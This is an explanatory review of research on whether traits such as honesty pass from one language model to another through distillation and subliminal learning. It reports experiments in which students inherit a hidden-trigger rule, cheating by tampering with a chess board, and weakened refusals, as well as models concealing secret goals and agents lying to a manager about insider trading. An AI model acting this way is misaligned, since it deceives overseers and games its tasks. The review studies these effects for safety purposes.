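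Cloud and colleagues confirmed the idea in a small image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on pictures of digits or on the outputs the teacher uses to classify them. The evidence from language models is mixed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that plain gradient descent, the method the theorem is about, failed to pass on an animal preference. Adam, a common variant that rescales the step for each weight separately, succeeded. Another group reports that plain gradient descent works after some tuning, but Blank and colleagues couldn't replicate that.

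### The dispute over mechanism

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi, Kempf, Barez and Brox, locates the signal in a few *divergence tokens*. If an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher continued the same list, they would agree on most of the numbers, but at a few positions one might write 384 where the other would write 391. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, by Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), reports that skipping those positions in training removes most of the effect. Tang and Yen's science solutions showed a similar pattern, though a larger part of the signal lay elsewhere. An early guess was that certain numbers and animals are entangled in a model, so that training it to write "087" more often also makes it say "owl" more often, but Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists when the training data leave out the entangled numbers.

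Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data but not what the student does with it. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a *steering vector*. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and adding a fixed vector to them can push its behaviour in a particular direction. (Konig and colleagues used the same technique to weaken refusal.) On this account, the owl prompt acts much like a vector added to the teacher's activations. The vector makes the teacher talk about owls and also changes the numbers it writes in ways specific to that model. A filter removes the talk of owls but leaves the changes to the numbers. The easiest way for a student with the same weights to reproduce those changes is to learn the vector, which also makes it love owls.

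Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, leaving the prompt in place, the student learned almost nothing. When they dropped the prompt and added only the vector, the student picked up the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along the learned vector removed more than half of the trait. That leaves a substantial part unexplained, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector accounts for all of it. They also compared 16 animals. Students tended to pick up preferences for the animals whose vector could steer the original model, and preferences for the four whose vector had no effect (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) didn't transfer at all.

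Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank determines how complicated a change it can make. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, rose to a peak, fell again at high ranks, and vanished when they trained all the weights. If they are right, a company that trains all of a successor's weights could expect little transfer of good or bad traits this way.

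This part of the argument has not held up well. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) throughout, although low ranks need a higher one. With the rate adjusted, low ranks transferred the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full training needed far more examples, but they also transferred it with datasets of up to a million. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than two passes over 25,800 different ones. That would make sense if the student needs many distinct divergence tokens to single out the right trait, much as the two-weight model above needed a second example with different slopes.

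Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context, which the reply doesn't dispute. They trained a Qwen model on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under its default system prompt, which introduces it as Qwen. At the best rank, the model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, not much above the original 8.9%. For two other animals, switching on the add-on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. If honesty were inherited like this, a successor might be honest under the system prompt it was trained with and lose most of that honesty when a customer wrote a different one.

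The most general account comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They start from the observation that the log-probability a model gives to a response is roughly the product of two vectors, one for the system prompt *s* and one for the user's prompt *p* together with the response *r*:

log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ φ(*s*) · ψ(*p*, *r*)

This approximation is the "log-linearity" in the paper's subtitle. It means that training on any example, whatever its subject, pushes a model slightly towards or away from the behaviour that a given system prompt would produce. One example makes no noticeable difference, but if thousands push the same way, their effects add up while the examples' other effects largely cancel out. Numbers from an owl-loving teacher push a model towards the behaviour that the owl prompt would produce, because they are on average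 slightly more probable with that prompt than without it.

If this is right, the teacher doesn't need to write the training data. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing set of preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. They scored each pair by how much a system prompt (such as an instruction to reply in Spanish) strengthened a model's preference for the better response, and trained a student on the highest-scoring pairs. The data contained no Spanish, yet the student replied in Spanish. Other selections gave students a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler. The selected data also worked on students from other model families. Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026) on a talk by one of the researchers give a possible explanation. Different models may represent prompts and responses in roughly the same way, so examples that lean towards a behaviour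 in one model also lean towards it in another.

Owl numbers don't work on other model families, probably because models share associations for meaningful text but not for arbitrary numbers. When Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same traits. This difference in shared associations would also explain two seemingly inconsistent results for Ministral-8B. In van der Weijden and colleagues' reproduction, it learned almost nothing from number sequences written by a copy of itself, yet in Tang and Yen's study it picked up harm avoidance from a Qwen teacher's science solutions. However, Dong and colleagues found some noisy transfer between families even with off-topic data, and traits sometimes fail to transfer between families through ordinary prose.

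These accounts are mostly compatible. Many weak correlations, strongest at a few tokens, could well add up to a steering vector in the student. The evidence contradicts only the claim that the effect occurs only with LoRA.

### How far the effect reaches

Rewritten text is far more common in training data than number sequences, so Gisler and colleagues had teacher models that favored particular animals paraphrase 1,000 sentences, most of them about topics such as software updates and microscopes. A judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on a dolphin-favoring teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

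Dolphin-loving teachers also paraphrased insults, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults made no significant difference, so frequent mentions of dolphins alone don't explain the rise. This is a concern for honesty, because a dishonest predecessor could paraphrase statements in praise of candour and its wording could still make the successor less honest.

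It is less certain that a teacher's attitude to a subject passes to its students along with the subject. Amjith and colleagues compared students of a teacher that loved cats with students of one that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, against 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the subject of cats. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. An honest model and a lying one differ in their attitude to the same subject, so a channel that transmitted only the subject could not pass on honesty.

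Favourite animals are also easy to produce with a one-line prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that take more learning. They trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and trained a student on the answers. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, against 95.2% for the teacher, a transfer ratio of about 0.48. The best system prompt they tried reached only 29.8%. The effect didn't transfer between model families in this case, even though the data were ordinary prose. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers counted no better than before.

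They also taught a model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill it could not have learned elsewhere. The student picked up part of this skill from unrelated text, but only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student trained on the teacher's words alone learned only to answer with four integers. The experiment also showed a limit of the steering-vector account. A vector optimised for the task did as well as the student on familiar kinds of input, explaining 39% of the variation in the correct outputs against the student's 38%. On inputs between the training values, the vector dropped to 11% and the student only to 29%.

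Two of the traits in *Beyond Owls* bear more directly on honesty. One teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, and otherwise in English. Its students, trained on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none of the others. A rule with a hidden trigger can evidently pass from model to model, and "lie about this one subject" is such a rule. The other teacher cheated at a chess task that it could win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games. Students trained only on the cheating teacher's probabilities for number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3%. Cheating is a form of reward hacking, and the experiment did not record whether the students were open about it.

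The refusal experiments by Konig and colleagues show how much the result varies between models. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each teacher and student complied with. The control students complied with 2 (Llama-2) and 6 (Qwen2.5).

| Strength of the alteration | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 14 | 45 | 94 | 97 |
| Llama-2 student | 1 | 5 | 25 | 33 |
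| Llama-2 transfer ratio | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 23 | 59 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 12 | 25 | 41 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The Llama student barely changed until its teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, whereas the Qwen student followed its teacher at every step. Konig and colleagues suspect that Llama's own safety training resisted the change. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, which makes 0.25 the more trustworthy of the two higher Llama figures. The study may also overstate what is strictly subliminal, because a model that has lost the ability to refuse could sound more compliant even when it answers a harmless question. And it only measured the loss of a good trait. (Transfer from aligned teachers is a separate matter.)

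Even with simple preferences, the outcome is hard to predict. In van der Weijden and colleagues' reproduction, one Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. But when the teacher preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students became less likely to name that animal. With too little data, a student may also learn a similar trait instead. Dong and colleagues found that a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. With 1,000 examples, only 2 of 16 students shifted more towards their teacher's animal than towards any other; with 40,000, 14 did. A developer who checks a small pilot dataset could therefore see little or no effect, then train on a full dataset that transmits the trait quite precisely.

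### Finding a trait nobody has named

A developer who knows which trait to look for can test the student for it. An unknown trait is harder to find, but since 2025 researchers have made progress on methods that go beyond reading the data for signs of one.

One approach is to recover the teacher's prompt from its data. A teacher's sequences are, on average, more probable under the prompt that produced them than under any other, so in principle one can search for the text that makes the data most probable. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, first optimise a string of numbers that takes the place of the prompt. They then ask the model to put this string into words, and keep the sentences that fit the data best. On number sequences from animal-loving teachers, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method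 even worked on data that had failed to change a student, which suggests that the trait is often in the data whether or not a particular student learns it. It was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector rather than a prompt.

Amjith and colleagues examine the student instead. They translate the changes in its weights into the words those changes make more likely, and this identified the trait of nearly every student they trained. But traits like "cat" and "purple" are single words, and a habit of overstating one's progress would be harder to recognise from a list of words.

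*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called STIFLE for traits that nobody has specified. The same teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. Every copy should pick up the teacher's trait to about the same degree, because the teacher had it throughout, but what the copies learn about the tasks should vary a lot. STIFLE therefore looks for a direction in the weights along which all the copies moved by a similar amount.

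Suppose three copies moved 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 units along the trait's direction, and 2, 8 and 5 units along the direction of some useful skill. The average change is 1 unit of trait and 5 of skill, so it points mostly toward the skill. STIFLE in effect divides each average by its variance, which gives 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 for the trait and 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.8 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely toward the trait. The full estimate is *S*⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average weight change and *S* is the matrix of the changes' variances and covariances across the datasets.

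Egan and colleagues tested this with animal preferences and ten tasks, including lists of minerals, computer code and summaries of news stories. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. This weakened the preference and barely reduced the student's performance on its task. When they pushed the weights much too far along the same direction, the student began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A developer could use this method to identify a trait without having guessed it beforehand.

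The method comes with a proof that assumes the trait passes on evenly across datasets and is unrelated to how well the student does the tasks. Both assumptions are plausible for a love of butterflies but doubtful for honesty. A teacher's candour about failed tests, for example, would show up in coding data but hardly at all in lists of minerals. STIFLE also doesn't distinguish wanted traits from unwanted ones. It returns the most consistent direction it finds, which might be honesty if the predecessor was honest, so a developer who routinely removed that direction might remove the honesty they wanted to keep. Egan and colleagues rightly present the method as a way to screen for traits that a person then has to interpret. They have tested it on only one small model, always with a trait that came from a system prompt.

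### What this means for a successor

How much of this applies to a successor depends on where its weights came from. A new model pretrained from scratch doesn't share its predecessor's starting weights, even if it learns from much the same text. The theorem then offers no guarantee, and the narrow number experiments suggest that the new model mostly won't pick up hidden patterns of this kind. It can still learn from the meaning and style of its predecessor's writing, as the students in the previous section did, and perhaps from weak correlations that different models share. A developer would be unwise to rely on anything subtler to make the new model honest.

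If the developer instead fine-tunes the predecessor and the successor from the same pretrained model, as may happen with an updated version, subliminal learning could pass on the predecessor's traits through code or maths that no filter would flag. Dishonest traits could pass on as easily as honest ones. Outsiders may not know whether two models share a pretrained model. Cloud and colleagues had to infer from the behaviour of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that they probably had a common origin.

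A successor can also start from the predecessor's finished weights. The two models are then identical, so *d* is zero and the predecessor's text adds nothing. If further training shifts the successor slightly, *d* points back towards the predecessor, and by the same theorem a small step of imitation pulls the successor that way. Because the pull is towards the predecessor as a whole, it would undo some of the new training along with any loss of honesty.

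## Why is honesty harder to copy than a preference?

A student that names owls whenever someone asks for its favourite animal has inherited its teacher's preference, because the preference is little more than a tendency to give that answer. Honesty, however, is a relation between what a model says and what it believes, and the training data contain only what the teacher said. A student can therefore repeat an honest teacher's sentence word for word without being honest, if it believes something else or has no belief on the matter.

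### The same sentence from another speaker

Suppose a user asks the teacher where a little-known chemist was born, and it answers "Vienna" because it learned this in pretraining. If the student never learned this but gives the same confident answer, it presents a guess as knowledge. Or suppose a user asks the teacher to open a web page, and it truthfully replies that it can't browse the web. A student that has a browsing tool but learns to give this reply misdescribes itself.

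Training can fix the chemist case by teaching the student the fact, which makes "Vienna" an honest answer. But it can't fix the browsing case, because a student that came to believe it had no browser would be sincere and still mislead anyone who relied on its self-reports.

Adding more data from an honest teacher doesn't solve the problem, because no example favours candour over imitation and some favour imitation. An honest teacher always says what it believes. The student could fit those answers by candour, which means saying what it believes itself, or by imitation, which means saying what the teacher believes. Where the two models agree, candour and imitation produce the same answer, so the example can't teach one rather than the other. Where they disagree, only imitation produces the answer in the data.

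The problem is much smaller when the evidence is in the prompt. If a transcript includes a log showing that one of ten tests failed, teacher and student can both read the log, so a student that learns to mention the failure is being honest too.

A lie about a fixed subject is also easy to copy. The small Llama model that picked up a Qwen model's denials about Xinjiang only had to learn a set of claims, much as other student models learned to say "owl". Specific lies could therefore carry over to successors better than general honesty.

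### Learning to guess

Behaviour cloning trains a model to reproduce an expert's responses, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Leo Gao (2021) argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that this teaches the model to guess whenever the expert knows more than the model does.

Suppose that, from what the student knows, the chemist was born in Vienna with a probability of 50%, Prague with 30% and Budapest with 20%. The teacher knows such things and never says "I'm not sure" about them, so a student that said it would fit the data badly. The best imitation is to name Vienna half the time, Prague 30% of the time and Budapest 20% of the time, always in the teacher's confident tone. Gao's footnote puts this in one line:

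P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*)

Here *x* is the response and *h* is the fact available to the teacher but not to the student. Drawing a response from P(*x*) is the same as picking a value of *h* at random, using the student's probabilities, then writing as if the value had been looked up. If the probabilities in the example are accurate, the student will be right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time but sound certain every time. Gao adds that nothing in the response shows that the model has guessed.

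The reverse happens when the student knows more than the speaker it imitates, as a successor often will. Training on a predecessor's honest "I don't know" then teaches the successor to say it doesn't know things it does know. Gao thinks this is generally less dangerous, though it might lead people to underestimate the model. A successor could easily make both errors, in different fields.

A guess of this kind creates a false impression of knowledge, though it isn't quite a lie, because the model doesn't believe its answer is false. MASK would mostly fail to detect it, because the model has no stable belief for its answer to contradict.

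Early experiments fitted the argument. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied how many fine-tuning examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned new facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another finding from 2024, that models' answers to unfamiliar questions mimic the answers to unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning data. If that is right, fine-tuning could also teach a model to admit ignorance, provided that the training responses do so on questions unfamiliar to the model.

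In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained only known facts.

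To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million invented facts, the model's score on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the random identifiers. The two drops should have been about equal if unfamiliar facts did their damage by teaching a model to guess. The likely cause is interference. A model represents "Bergadena" much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's own earlier outputs cut the original 15-point loss to about 2.

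This is good evidence about forgetting, but it does little to weaken the guessing account. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model had previously answered correctly, whereas Gao's argument is about questions it could never answer. Inventing a life story for someone the model knows nothing about is closer to dishonesty than forgetting where Milan is, which is a loss of accuracy.

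In August 2026, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues studied that behaviour in *Stick to What You Know*. They had a model split human volunteers' responses to about 3,500 prompts into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base model (a pretrained Qwen with 4 billion parameters) five questions, twice each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and at most two produced a contradicting one. By this test, about a fifth of the factual claims that ordinary fine-tuning would have taught the base model to state were unknown to it.

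They then trained three students on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. The training sets differed in how many of the factual claims in the ordinary responses were within the base model's knowledge. The table shows the results of asking the students for biographies of 500 people.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported by evidence in the rest |
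|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three students saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one whose other responses stayed within its knowledge learned much from them. The unfamiliar claims probably taught the other two to answer even when they didn't know the answer. Interference between similar names can't easily explain the difference. Making half of the other responses unfamiliar did nearly as much harm as making all of them unfamiliar, so cleaning up most of a dataset may not be enough.

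Becker and colleagues measured accuracy and refusal, not honesty, and a refusal is honest only if the model can't answer. The cautious student gave far fewer correct claims in total. A similar student, built by the same method, refused some creative-writing requests that required no special knowledge. The comparison covers one base model and one dataset, and the responses in the 0% condition contained somewhat fewer claims.

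Training a student on its own writing doesn't avoid the problem, because a base model makes things up too. When Becker and colleagues tried an existing method that replaces factual responses with the base model's own, 34.0% of the claims in the student's biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

On-policy distillation also starts from the student's own text. It often outperforms SFT, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* offers a theory of why, in which the teacher is a noisy version of the expert the student should match. But the teacher and student still have different beliefs. If the student writes "I'm not sure where she was born", a teacher that knows the answer will probably give those words a low score.

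### Borrowed self-reports

A fact is true no matter who states it, but a self-report that is true of the teacher can be false when the student repeats it. The student may also adopt a self-report that its training data never contained.

To show this, researchers collected several commercial models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions and dropped every example that named a model or an AI company. They fine-tuned other models on the rest, then asked those models who they were. One was the pretrained version of OLMo-3-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI. It claimed to be a GPT model in 45.5% of its responses to questions about its identity after training on answers written by people, and in 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's answers. Training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers had a larger effect, raising OLMo's claims to be Claude from 2.8% with the human answers to 52.8%.

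GPT-4o is telling the truth when it says that OpenAI made it, but the same claim from OLMo is false. It probably isn't a lie, though, because a model fresh from pretraining has no settled view of who it is. OLMo claimed to be GPT in about a quarter of its responses before any fine-tuning. The likely explanation is that pretraining data now contain a lot of chatbot text, often with the chatbot's name attached, so the student recognises the style and infers who is speaking. When another model rewrote the Claude answers in "caveman" English, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three students tested, and the third kept a little under half of it.

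A model trained on another model's outputs can claim that model's identity without adopting its positions. A large Qwen chat model claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of responses after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human ones. But it kept Qwen's positions on sensitive questions about China. When asked about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China in all five attempts, while Claude described the island's status as contested.

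These exploratory tests used one training run per setting, and some teachers, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had little effect on OLMo. The tests covered only claims about identity. Statements about abilities and flaws matter more to a developer checking a successor, and a student could copy those by the same inference. For example, a student that writes like a model that can't browse the web may conclude that it can't either.

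### Practising confession

A developer could avoid borrowed self-reports by training the student to report on something it has just done. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried this in *Spilling the Beans*, using a method called self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the false answers, so the model learned both to make errors and to admit them.

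The researchers tested it on much longer tasks in which the system prompt gave the model a goal and told it to keep the goal secret. In one task, the model had to arrange travel for a group of visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more. In another, it posed as a tutor while trying to obtain the user's email address. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the model whether it had a hidden goal. The researchers scored the replies with F1, a measure that combines the share of hidden goals exposed with the share of admissions that were correct. The untrained model always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98, and when asked follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

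Training on a few hundred admissions of factual error produced honest self-reports in a very different setting. Part of the effect may be disobedience rather than honesty, because confessing meant ignoring the system prompt. In a separate test, the model put system instructions above conflicting user requests 61% of the time after the training, down from 72% before. Li and colleagues think this weaker obedience contributed to the effect but probably wasn't the main cause.

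One of their follow-up experiments is the most direct evidence that honesty depends on the student's beliefs. They picked very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong on all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. One training set called the correct answers true and the model's wrong answers false, and the other did the reverse. The first set, whose admissions matched the facts, produced hardly any honesty about hidden goals. The second, whose admissions matched the model's beliefs, restored much of the effect despite being factually wrong. A teacher that knows more than its student would naturally write data like the first set.

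The method has a serious side effect. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that GPT-4.1 trained by the original recipe got 43% of short factual questions wrong, though it had answered all of them correctly before. The researchers hoped to avoid this by having the model confess to errors it already made. They asked GPT-4.1 each exam question ten times and kept the questions it got right in 40% to 80% of attempts. They built two training sets from these questions, one with wrong answers the model had never given (foreign errors) and one with wrong answers from its own attempts.

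| | Untrained | Foreign errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on questions GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 9% | 48% | 11% |
| Confession under pressure to conceal | 5 | 48 | 5 |

The lower row shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model confessed after wrong answers than after right ones, under a system prompt with instructions to defend the answer and hide any mistake. Training the model on its own errors preserved its accuracy but did not make it more honest under this pressure. On the hidden-goal tasks, the model trained on errors that were not its own had a nearly perfect detection score, and the model trained on its own errors scored far lower.

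Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations, and neither worked. One is that a model believes its own mistakes, so training it to say "my answer was false" teaches it to disown something it believes. If so, training a model to confess to errors it seldom makes should work better than training it to confess to errors it makes often. They trained one model on errors that appeared in 13% of attempts on average and another on errors that appeared in 65%, using equally difficult questions. The two models did almost equally badly at revealing hidden goals.

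They also found that training a model on its own errors doesn't just give it a reflex of rejecting whatever it has said. A model with only that reflex should reject its own wrong answers but accept those from other sources. The model trained on its own errors did reject its own answers more often than the other model (47% against 27%), but both rejected 89% of wrong answers from other sources.

The result on belief casts doubt on whether the hard-question experiment settles the matter, but it doesn't refute that view. The test was small, and foreign errors are by construction ones the model never believes, so the effect of their source can't be separated from the effect of disbelief. A model trained on foreign errors also learns to say things it knows are false and then admit it, whereas a model trained on its own errors only admits mistakes. This difference may also matter, because revealing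 a secret goal is more like admitting a lie. Li and colleagues suggest that training on confessions would have had more to correct, since teaching GPT-4.1 to give false answers, with no confessions, cut the accuracy of its later admissions from 99% to 72%. All of this work used GPT-4.1, and the follow-up mostly relied on a single random seed.

For a successor, the results pose a dilemma. Many of the errors in a predecessor's transcripts will be foreign to it. Training on both the errors and the confessions may spread honesty, but at a large cost in accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained only on the confessions and left the errors as context, the honesty mostly failed to spread, and the model revealed none of the details of its hidden goals. (Rewarding a successor for confessing what it actually did is a different approach, which depends on grading and not on copying.)

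### How closely students match their teachers

Even a trait that doesn't depend on belief can be lost when copying is imperfect. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained over 4,000 models to measure how closely a student model copies the teacher whose outputs it is trained on. Most of the models classified images or sounds, and a few were tiny language models. In the main experiments, the student had the same design and starting weights as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. As a control, they trained other models without the teacher's outputs.

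On one set of images, the most heavily distilled student disagreed with the teacher almost as often as a control model did (on 15.1% of pictures, compared with 15.3%). When teachers fitted their training data less closely, the students did follow them, and disagreement fell from 19.6% to 13.6%. But the extra agreement was mostly on pictures the teacher got wrong, where agreement rose by about 12 percentage points, much more than on pictures it got right. In many settings, the most accurate students had learned from a dummy target that rated every answer equally likely, so a student that improves after distillation hasn't necessarily learned much from its teacher.

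Mason-Williams and colleagues consider it a safety concern that students copy their teacher's mistakes. Part of the imbalance could be a ceiling effect, since models that learn the same task will agree on most of the right answers anyway and have more room to converge on the wrong ones. These results concern accuracy and agreement in models far simpler than a chat assistant. If the pattern did hold for honesty, students of a mostly honest teacher would differ from other models in copying its occasional lies.

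A student can also copy its teacher too closely. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) define *teacher hacking* as a student getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the target the teacher was supposed to match. Normally nobody can measure the student's distance from that target, so they built a chain of models in which they could. A 3-billion-parameter model served as the target, an 800-million-parameter teacher learned from it, and a 250-million-parameter student learned from the teacher.

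Over 50 passes through a fixed set of the teacher's news summaries, the student became more and more like the teacher. Its distance from the ideal shrank at first, then grew as it began to reproduce the teacher's flaws. This reversal didn't happen when the teacher or the student wrote new responses throughout training, and distance from the ideal held steady when training stopped after one to three passes. A wider range of prompts also reduced the problem.

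Tiapkin and colleagues measured distance between whole distributions of text, so their result covers honesty only as one small part of a model's behaviour. The remedy, varied data, keeps a student from learning accidental features of a particular dataset. But in the experiments on subliminal learning, larger sets of distinct examples made students reproduce their teacher's traits more precisely, which is desirable only if the teacher's real tendencies are good.

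Some of the damage from copying is superficial. According to *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, a 2026 post, Qwen models became worse at mathematics after training on other models' replies to everyday requests, even when the teacher was the much stronger GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The post attributes this to the student adopting an unfamiliar style and reasoning badly in it. A small amount of further training on the student's own earlier replies usually restored most of the lost ability. The experiments measured only capability, but if an honest teacher's influence is equally tied to style, the same further training might remove that influence too.

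Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) write in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that distillation can damage a student model's truthfulness and machine ethics while its ordinary performance holds up. They measure truthfulness by whether a model favours true answers over popular misconceptions, for example San Francisco over China as the origin of fortune cookies. They measure machine ethics by whether it favours statements such as "I borrowed money from someone and paid it back". They attribute the damage to students' limited capacity and to training data that seldom touch on either property.

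The repair by Shubham and colleagues trains the student on pairs of better and worse statements while penalising changes to its other behaviour. It improved the truthfulness measure by 1.6% to 6.1% in students with up to 1.2 billion parameters. But they compare students before and after the repair and give no scores for the teachers, so they don't show whether distillation reduced truthfulness, or by how much. Their truthfulness measure also tests accuracy, not honesty. To find out whether distillation damages honesty, researchers would have to test both the teacher and the student, comparing each model's statements with its beliefs.

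## Has honesty itself been passed from one model to another?

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of inherited honesty. In October, the researchers used small honesty-trained models to reduce deception in other models, some of them much larger.

### Lying about an insider tip

The test simulates a trading desk where an AI agent manages a company's investments. Public information suggests leaving one stock alone, but a colleague passes on a confidential tip that a merger is imminent. The agent decides whether to trade on the tip and reports its reasons to a manager, who then asks whether it knew about the merger in advance. In the team version, one agent gathers information, a second recommends a strategy, and a third decides and writes the report. No prompt tells the agents to use the tip or hide it, although the harshest of the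 four system prompts encourages them to lie and break the law for profit.

The tip is in the agent's prompt, so a false account of the trade is very probably a lie rather than a mistake. A judge model also counts reports that omit the tip as dishonest, whereas MASK tests only for outright falsehoods. But because the teacher and student can both read the tip, the test can't show whether a student learns to be honest about the limits of its knowledge.

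Onyame and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Before any honesty training, single agents traded on the tip and kept up the deception when questioned in 31% of runs, compared with 62% for teams.

The honesty training used a public dataset in which an assistant discloses harmful instructions it has received or admits earlier dishonesty. None of the data involves insider trading. Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model in each family on 10,000 of these examples, which gave them three teachers. They then fine-tuned all seven students on the same examples, but trained a small add-on instead of all the weights. The last step was on-policy distillation, in which each student wrote its own responses to 9,836 further prompts from the dataset and the teacher from its family supplied probabilities for each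 next token.

At every token, training reduces the gap between the student's probabilities *p* and the teacher's *q*, summed over every possible next token *v*:

gap = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

Suppose a user asks the student whether it lied earlier, and it did. The student begins its reply with "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time, while the teacher's figures are 20% and 80%. The gap is 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. It would shrink to 0.22 if the student moved to 50–50, and to zero if it matched the teacher. The penalty is largest for things the student often writes and the teacher rarely would. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses the same formula to train a model towards a copy of itself with a safety policy in its prompt. It explains that this weighting suits safety training because the aim is to stop the student from producing bad responses, even if it never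 learns every good one.

Across all conditions, persistent deception by single agents fell from 31% to 16% after SFT and to 6% after distillation. For teams it fell from 62% to 30% and then 15%. The table shows what teams did in the hardest condition, where missing a profit target meant layoffs and possibly the agent's own deletion. The figures are averages over the four system prompts.

| Share of all team runs | Before training | After SFT | After distillation |
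|---|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 96% | 65% | 45% |
| Traded and misreported the reason | 87% | 55% | 37% |
| Traded, misreported and kept it up when asked | 87% | 51% | 28% |

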